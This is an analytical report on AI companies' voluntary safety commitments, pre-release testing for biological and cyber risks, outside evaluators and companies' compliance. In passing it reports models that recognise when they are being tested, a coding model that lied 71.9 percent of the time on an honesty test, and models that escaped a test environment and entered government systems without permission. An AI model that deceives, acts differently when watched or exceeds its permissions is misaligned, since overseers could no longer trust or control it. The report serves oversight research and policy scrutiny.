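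The board meeting is the only milestone at which directors would ask whether the company had kept to the Accord, and the only one a company can miss without breaking a promise. Oddly, companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have standards for the auditor to check. They write those standards themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had tested anything.

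Still, the dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. If a company has not published a plan for its controls by New Year's Day, anyone will see that it missed a deadline. The other milestones will be harder to verify, because the companies promised to announce only the plan.

### The texts compared

None of the texts sets a penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, although a regulator might treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice. The last column of the table below shows what companies promised to do if a model did badly in testing.

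| Text | Models covered | Testing | Disclosure | Outside check | If a model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | More powerful overall than the industry frontier | Red-teaming for major public releases | Public report on each significant release | Outside experts join the red-teaming | No step specified |
| White House, September 2023 | More powerful overall than the company's own best | The same, with each danger covered where relevant | The same | The same | No step specified |
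| Bletchley, November 2023 | The "next generation" | By developers and governments, before and after deployment | Governments plan to share results with one another | Government testing, with no published terms of access | No step specified |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Equal to or beyond the most advanced models | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training | Public, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details | Company explains how it involves outsiders, "if at all" | Add safeguards or, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy |
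| Accord, September 2026 | "Frontier models", without a definition | Monitoring during training and deployment | No public report required | External auditor or evaluator | Fix the problem |

In 2023 companies gave their clearest promise to publish, in 2024 to stop, and in 2026 to accept an outside check, but no single text contains all three promises.

### Are vague promises worth having?

Critics of voluntary commitments object that a vague promise lets a company claim credit for being responsible while doing what it would have done anyway. The wording of the commitments supports this objection, because it lets each company decide what counts as an "intolerable" risk, when outside testing is "appropriate" and whether a safeguard is good enough. Researchers who score companies on their compliance must first define compliance themselves.

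Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defended early commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on this, because it requires little of developers until a model has the capability. Engineers also learn which protections they need to build, and roughly by when.

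Karnofsky accepted that the frameworks of the time were unfinished. He thought companies should try them and improve them, so that governments could eventually base laws on practices that had already worked. He argued that waiting for a mature science of AI risk could mean having no plan when the first dangerous model appeared. He also disclosed a personal interest, his marriage to Anthropic's president.

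His argument is a good reason to tolerate a badly chosen threshold in a first attempt. It is a weaker defence of a promise too loose for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it, because nobody learns from trying out such a promise. The texts since 2023 show some of the improvement he hoped for. The Seoul commitments filled the largest gap in the White House ones by dealing with bad test results, and the Accord replaced "if at all" with an auditor. But the Accord has no thresholds, which shows that a later text can also be weaker.

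Revision is also risky, because a company free to correct bad thresholds can also raise inconvenient ones. Developers have made their frameworks both stricter and looser. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain such changes publicly, which at least lets outsiders judge the reasons. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a useful minimum standard even for provisional thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons meets that standard only if someone can measure how much help a model gives a novice.

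## What can testing before release establish?

Developers estimate how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon by testing a safer, similar task, because measuring this directly would mean letting novices try to make one. They can choose a poor task, run the test badly or read too much into the score, and outsiders often have too little access to notice these mistakes.

### From a feared harm to a decision

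Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes one such test in detail. The test starts from two harms the company fears. In the first, which Anthropic calls CB-1, someone with basic technical training uses a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the second, CB-2, a well-funded team uses a model in place of one of the few specialists in the world who could help design a new weapon of either kind.

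For known biological weapons, one of Anthropic's proxy tasks (safer substitutes for actual weapons work) was to write complete laboratory instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus is hard to work with, but scientists had already published a method. The participants were PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence, and each had 16 hours.

Anthropic gave the participants a version of the model without the usual safeguards, plus search and research tools, to get the model's best performance. It also ran the model alone five times with a wider set of tools, in case people were using it badly. Graders then checked each set of instructions for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would consider the result notable if the people who had the model's help averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

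| Who wrote the instructions | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six other biologists who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete set of instructions, and the group's average was well below the threshold.

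Anthropic then had to weigh this result against conflicting ones. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for both. More than a dozen experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help. Their median rating of that help was 2 out of 4, which Anthropic treats as a meaningful sign of CB-1. None gave it a 4, the rating for help that only a world-leading expert could match. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

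Anthropic has largely stopped trying to prove that its best models fall below the CB-1 threshold. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, so it assumes that its recent models do and adds the matching safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle an unclear result, and it means the release decision now depends more on whether the safeguards work than on what the model can do.

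The virology trial's average score is an incomplete measure of risk, because a terrorist group needs only one good set of instructions. The best result matters at least as much, and it had two critical failures. The scores are also noisy. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than those with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

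The last step, from scores to a decision, is the hardest for outsiders to check. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2 in November, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but he wanted Anthropic to explain what higher number would have reached it.

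### What 200 failures prove

Suppose testers ask a model 200 times to carry out a harmful task, and it fails every time. This doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, even if the attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, and representative of what real users would try.

A model with a true success rate of 1.5 percent would still fail all 200 attempts, and so pass the test, about one time in twenty, because 0.985 multiplied by itself 200 times is about 0.05. The test therefore rules out success rates above about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. When every attempt fails, statisticians can estimate this limit with the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of attempts. Here, 3 divided by 200 is 1.5 percent.

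At that rate, a million attempts at the task would produce about 15,000 successes. This is the upper limit consistent with the test, and the true number might be zero. Most uses of a model are harmless. If only one use in 10,000 is an attempt at the harmful task, a million uses include 100 attempts and, at worst, one or two successes. Society could tolerate one or two successes at writing a convincing scam email, but not at making a weapon that could kill thousands.

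Lower success rates are even easier to miss. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would pass the 200-attempt test 98 percent of the time, yet still succeed about 100 times in a million attempts. Testers would need three million attempts without a success to lower the upper limit to one in a million. They might manage that with a cheap automated test, but not with a trial in which each attempt takes a biologist 16 hours.

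The calculation also gives too low an upper limit, because test attempts are rarely independent. Testers may have written 20 requests and tried each one ten times. If the model fails a request for the same reason every time, they have learned little more than they would have from 20 attempts, and the upper limit is closer to 14 percent.

The attempts are also usually unrepresentative of real misuse. A determined attacker who fails will reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or pass the answer to another program. Even without these tactics, someone who tries 100 times at a 1.5 percent success rate has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Tests can also overstate the risk, because many testers are experts and most criminals are not. The 1.5 percent describes the testers' attempts, and applying it to anyone else's requires a separate argument.

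### How tests miss abilities

Testing that fails to draw out a model's full capabilities makes the model look safer than it is, and a company under pressure to launch has little reason to test more thoroughly. Only seven of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 included an intention to draw out those capabilities.

Refusals are a common obstacle to testing. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two unfinished versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the external biology filters switched off, but the model still refused many requests. On one task, designing DNA fragments to evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, it wholly or partly refused 23 percent of attempts. On a set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers.

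Some of these refusals were also misleading, because the model declined and offered a safer alternative but then included much of the content originally requested. A tester who counted every refusal as a failure to do the task would have underestimated what the model could do and thought its safeguards were stronger than they were.

For a later model, OpenAI supplied a version without refusals alongside the one it described as the likely launch version, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since Anthropic found that its own version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did them badly.

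Time is another limit. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand. They reported that they did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test.

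A model's abilities can also grow after the test. In May 2026, a month after Mythos Preview launched, the UK AI Security Institute published results for a newer version, which it had tested on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and ten failures would have been compatible with a rate as high as 26 percent.

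The institute also found that results depend on how many tokens (fragments of text) a model may read and write. It set the limit at 2.5 million for one comparison but has used up to 100 million in other experiments. It expected models to do better with higher limits and better surrounding software. Results can improve without any change to the model itself. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure of an RNA design task when Anthropic gave it more time and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts. Users will keep finding such improvements while a model is available, so a test before release can show only what the model could do with the tools that existed then.

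Testers call a test saturated when models have become too good at it for the test to be useful. Anthropic dropped the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated. A test can lose its value well before models reach a perfect score. On a set of questions about practical virology, Anthropic's threshold is the average score of human experts, 22.1 percent. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent and Mythos Preview 57.4 percent, so exceeding the threshold no longer separates a worrying model from its predecessors. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the same test with SecureBio.

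Small changes in method can also alter the results. When Anthropic updated the way it runs these virology questions, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. It has more serious doubts about its DNA-screening test and plans to stop using it. The test may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not.

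Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

### How much does a model help a novice?

Most frameworks define at least one threshold by how much a model helps someone with limited training, so a direct study would recruit such people and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Researchers would give everyone the same harmless task and compare the two groups' results. The difference is called uplift.

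Such studies are slow and expensive, especially if participants work in a real laboratory. Asking participants for written instructions is cheaper but does not test manual skill. Anthropic stressed that even a perfect set of instructions in its virology trial would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

Choosing what to compare the model with is difficult. OpenAI's threshold is defined by how much a model helps beyond the tools available in 2021. A comparison group that searches the web today will often see AI-written answers, which makes the newest model's contribution look smaller than it would against 2021 tools.

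Testers often use trained scientists instead, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Several of the experts who examined Mythos Preview thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them suggested this might be because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. The tests of Mythos 5.1 support that worry, because users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans.

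In a separate exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise could not measure uplift directly. The general microbiologists also all had PhDs, so their results are a poor guide to what an undergraduate could do.

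### What outside evaluators receive

A developer that chooses the task, runs the test and interprets the score is assessing its own work. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, although outside evaluators tested versions with and without safeguards and contributed to the launch decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that a company lacks. It recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer.

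Evaluators' access varies widely. SecureBio got eight days with unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 and published its own report. The UK AI Security Institute received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published its results on its own blog. Apollo Research will see source code and training data under the agreement it signed with OpenAI in November 2026.

METR had some of the widest access so far when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed staff, and saw data on training and computing power and results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

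Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the report's findings depended on the missing material. Readers can therefore tell whether the findings rely on evidence they cannot see.

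Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could make it too, and readers of the published version can't tell which motive was behind the cuts.

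### Testing a model and auditing a claim

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 by giving it tasks and measuring what it could do. An audit, by contrast, examines whether a company's statements match its evidence and whether the company follows its own procedures. Auditors therefore need to see internal records and talk to staff, not just use the model.

METR carried out something close to an audit alongside its work on research speed. Anthropic's framework treats it as a warning sign if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly increased its research speed, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two, and the company added that "it seems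 plausible we do exceed this factor". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it gave readers more confidence than the company had in private, which testing Claude could not have revealed.

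If a company ran a weak test and reported it honestly, an auditor can confirm every number and the model may still be dangerous. Auditors also depend on records that someone has chosen to keep and show them. Experts can disagree about what even good records mean, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic removed. A release decision therefore needs outsiders who can repeat the important tests as well as outsiders who can read the files. The White House Accord's call for an "auditor or evaluator" blurs this distinction.

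### Payment, access and publication

The developer often pays the evaluator. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announced that the OpenAI Foundation also gave $17.2 million to a separate part of SecureBio that looks for new pathogens. SecureBio's AI team published a critical assessment while the grant was still undecided, which is evidence that it did not hold back. Still, an organisation that expects a large grant has a reason to soften its criticism, and outsiders can't see what it leaves out.

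An evaluator that takes no payment can still have a conflict of interest. METR accepts no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that working with unreleased models and receiving free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Accenture, whose evaluators are to have employee-like access inside Anthropic, also has a business relationship with the company to promote its AI tools. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers, so a rule against all ties might leave few competent evaluators.

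Control over access may give developers more power over evaluators than money does. An evaluator that loses a fee can look for another funder, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Even a publicly funded institute has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model. Evaluators already know that they might not be invited back after an unwelcome report, so a developer doesn't need to threaten them.

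Evaluators have responded mainly by setting minimum terms and disclosing when a company falls short of them. The standard that often calls for 20 business days of testing, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It also covers conflicts of interest, and the public knows how few days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model because of it. SecureBio also applies its own principles to every assessment.

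Governments have also published advice. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to make transparency the default and to publish enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. Publishing that much is difficult in biology, where a full description of a test might help an attacker, but other evaluators could still repeat the work in private.

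Some critics want outsiders to do more than repeat existing tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, recommends that the company develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and conduct independent risk assessments. An evaluator that helps choose the task and threshold can catch mistakes that rerunning the company's own test would not reveal.

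Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. Evaluators would then depend less on any single client, and they would be more independent still if someone other than the developers decided who received the money. But evaluators would still need developers to give them access to unreleased models, and a company that disliked one report could give the next evaluator less time.

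## Have developers kept their promises?

Outsiders can usually check a developer's promises only against what the developer publishes. On that evidence, the leading companies have done much of what they promised in 2023 and 2024, but they often acted late or interpreted the wording in their own favor. Several smaller signatories have not published the safety framework they promised at Seoul. There is too little public evidence to judge whether companies have kept some important promises, such as protecting model weights from theft.

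### The White House commitments

The most thorough check so far covers the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores all 16 companies that made them, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on public reporting, for example, has seven, including whether a company reports its safety evaluations and whether it reports its models' limitations. The researchers gave a company a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence, in what the company itself had published by December 31, 2024, that it had done what it promised.

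Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 76 percent of the time. The full team resolved the disagreements, many of which it attributed to the commitments' vague wording. For instance, it is hard to decide whether a company is "advancing privacy".

On average, companies earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five had published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every danger on the White House's list, and only those two had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

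Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23 percent. The difference is Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in the table of results.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. It does not show that the company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Nvidia could protect its model weights well and still get a zero for not disclosing how. It would have a good reason not to, since a detailed description of the defences might help a thief. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model, although some of those models may have been too weak for the commitments to cover.

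Some of the scoring was generous, too. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-made audio and images, largely because those without models that generate either got the points automatically. Every company got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because all 16 belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores are best read as a measure of how much each company can show, so a company with a low score may be careless or merely secretive.

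### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a later assessment published in July, covers safety practices in general, including many that companies never promised. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3, including survey answers from five of the companies. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades on the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

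| Company | White House indicators with public evidence, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index score, June 2026 | Index grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 0.65 | D- |
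| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | 0.33 | F |

The leaders look much better in the first column because it measures them against promises that were fairly easy to keep. The index reviewers judged whether the companies' practices were good enough for the risks, and gave none of the nine a grade above C+.

On risk assessment, the reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with documenting their tests, testing versions of their models without refusals, and using outside testers. They thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. One reviewer said xAI's tests had "gaping holes", including no results on whether its models could speed up AI research.

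The reviewers also found that no company had run a trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. That criticism applies only to the models chosen for the index. Anthropic had published its virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview two months before the reviewers' cutoff date for evidence.

The finding on independent review is harder to dispute. Almost no company had outsiders check the safety evaluations it ran itself. Some outsiders ran their own tests of the models, but developers had paid some of these testers, and companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish their findings.

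The reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The institute campaigns on AI policy, and a few of its indicators reflect its own aims. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey. One of the reviewers runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. A company could keep every promise and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. But the four companies in both assessments rank in nearly the same order in each, so the institute's politics probably don't explain much of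 the ranking.

Neither set of scores shows how a company fell short. The company may have broken a promise outright, kept it late, kept it only on a narrow reading, or promised something that nobody outside can check. A late report is still useful, and a company may have kept an uncheckable promise in full, so individual cases are worth examining.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

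The simplest promise to check is the one made at Seoul to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed in December 2025 that 12 of them had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

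Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Twelve of 20 is therefore the best available count for late 2026, though one of the other four may have published a framework since.

Mistral and Z.ai broke this promise. They had a clear task and a deadline, and more than a year after the deadline they had not done it. The index reviewers wrote that Z.ai leaves the matter to guidance from the Chinese government, and they called this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks. Either position might be a reason not to sign, but both companies did.

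xAI kept the promise late. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version that August. Nvidia, which joined after the summit, was still missing from METR's list in March 2025 but had published by December.

Not all of the 12 frameworks contain the thresholds and the commitment to stop that the companies had promised at Seoul. METR compared them in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On this stricter count, fewer than a third of the signatories had kept their promises. Four of those six are the companies that the index reviewers accused of retreating from their pause pledges.

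### Late system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and described it as state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks. Even the narrow wording of the July 2023 White House commitments therefore covered the model, which meant Google had promised to publish a report on it. Google had made similar promises at Seoul, but it released the model without a model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called this one of the most irresponsible releases in recent memory, because nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model at all.

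Google said the model was still "experimental". According to Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports*, the company told TechCrunch that it had finished safety testing and would publish the card once the model was public and stable. But Google had already released the model to users of the free version of Gemini, so it was public in the ordinary sense. The explanation also didn't apply to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model that Google no longer called experimental and that had no card either.

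Google published a technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 2.5 Pro, il rapporto tecnico di Google è troppo vago* noted that the report did not mention Google's own safety framework, and that Google leaves some findings about dangerous capabilities out of such reports. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought the report had too little detail to show whether Google was keeping its public commitments.

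The White House text sets no deadline for a report, so Google could argue that it kept its promise. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and millions may do so in the first few weeks. Google says it had the test results at launch, so it could have published them then.

OpenAI and xAI also released products before publishing system cards for them. OpenAI first launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a card. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. Although xAI never made the White House commitments, it had agreed at Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. One of its safety advisers said at the time that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at launch. The companies faced no obvious penalty for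 the delays.

### Narrow readings

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. This did not break the company's promise of public reports as worded in July 2023, because OpenAI already sold stronger models. But GPT-4.1 was a major product that other companies built on, and most of them would probably have been surprised to learn that the promise did not cover it.

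A case from February 2026 is harder to defend. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. Gallagher describes the company's response in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, drawing on work by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

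OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found no ambiguity in the text. OpenAI may well have described its intent accurately, since companies often draft rules badly. But it also admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. On its reading, the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably detect, so a model could have that ability for some time before OpenAI applied the safeguards.

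The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

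If that is right, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google referred them to tests of the old one. Even if it is wrong, Google more than doubled a score without publishing new results. Google may have kept its promise to evaluate, since the framework required testing and the company eventually reported some, but outsiders couldn't see it doing so.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on their own. This comes close to a plainly broken promise. A company that can decide after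 the test which models a limit covers has hardly limited itself. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

That case does show that a commitment is easier to check when it includes a number. Anyone could compare 71.9 with 50 and ask xAI to explain the difference, but critics of GPT-5.3-Codex had to argue about what a paragraph meant.

### Shortened testing and other promises that outsiders can't check

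In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to do work that had once taken months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

This explanation is plausible for some tests. A computer can mark thousands of answers overnight, so a company that has automated its marking needs less time. The explanation is less convincing for work that depends on people, such as a trial with biologists or an expert's attempts to get around the safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety suffered without knowing which tests OpenAI shortened and what it stopped finding as a result.

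None of the White House, Bletchley or Seoul texts sets a minimum time for testing, so the length of OpenAI's testing could not have broken a promise made in them. Even one afternoon of red-teaming would count. OpenAI's later arrangement with SecureBio was easier to judge because it set a number of days for testing, and OpenAI gave SecureBio one day less.

Some promises became hard to check because a company keeps two sets of rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project says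 this broke California law, which OpenAI disputes.

OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and classed Astra at the highest level for cybersecurity. It describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. This was a serious gap in a year when OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment. The system cards don't reveal whether OpenAI assigned all the tiers privately. If it did, it kept its promise to assess the models but failed to show it.

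Frequent revisions make compliance even harder to check. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, so anyone judging a release must first work out which version applied at the time.

Companies sometimes interpret their commitments in their own favour. Meta considered its promise to share information about risks fulfilled because it had published material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but did not specify whether the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers thought more highly of an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments beside what it has done about them. Such a page gives critics specific claims to check, though it doesn't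 prove that a company kept its word.

### Releases where companies did what they promised

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not keep well enough to users' limits. This is the clearest recent example of a company acting on a bad result. As OpenAI's head of safety systems told CBS News, a model that is careful about its limits may also give up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. So OpenAI withheld a model that was better at finishing its work, which is what customers pay for.

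OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision, because customers dislike software that does things they did not authorise. It announced the decision days after admitting that its models had entered Australian government systems without permission, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* called the decision a rare instance of a major developer pulling a release over safety. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed it but wanted independent, government-approved regulators to verify such judgements. His point applies to good decisions too, because the public has only OpenAI's word for how far the model fell short.

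Google's conduct has improved considerably since Gemini 2.5 Pro. On September 30, 2026, it announced Gemini 4 Argon and at first limited access to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It also gave the US government early access and planned to collect testers' comments before a wider release.

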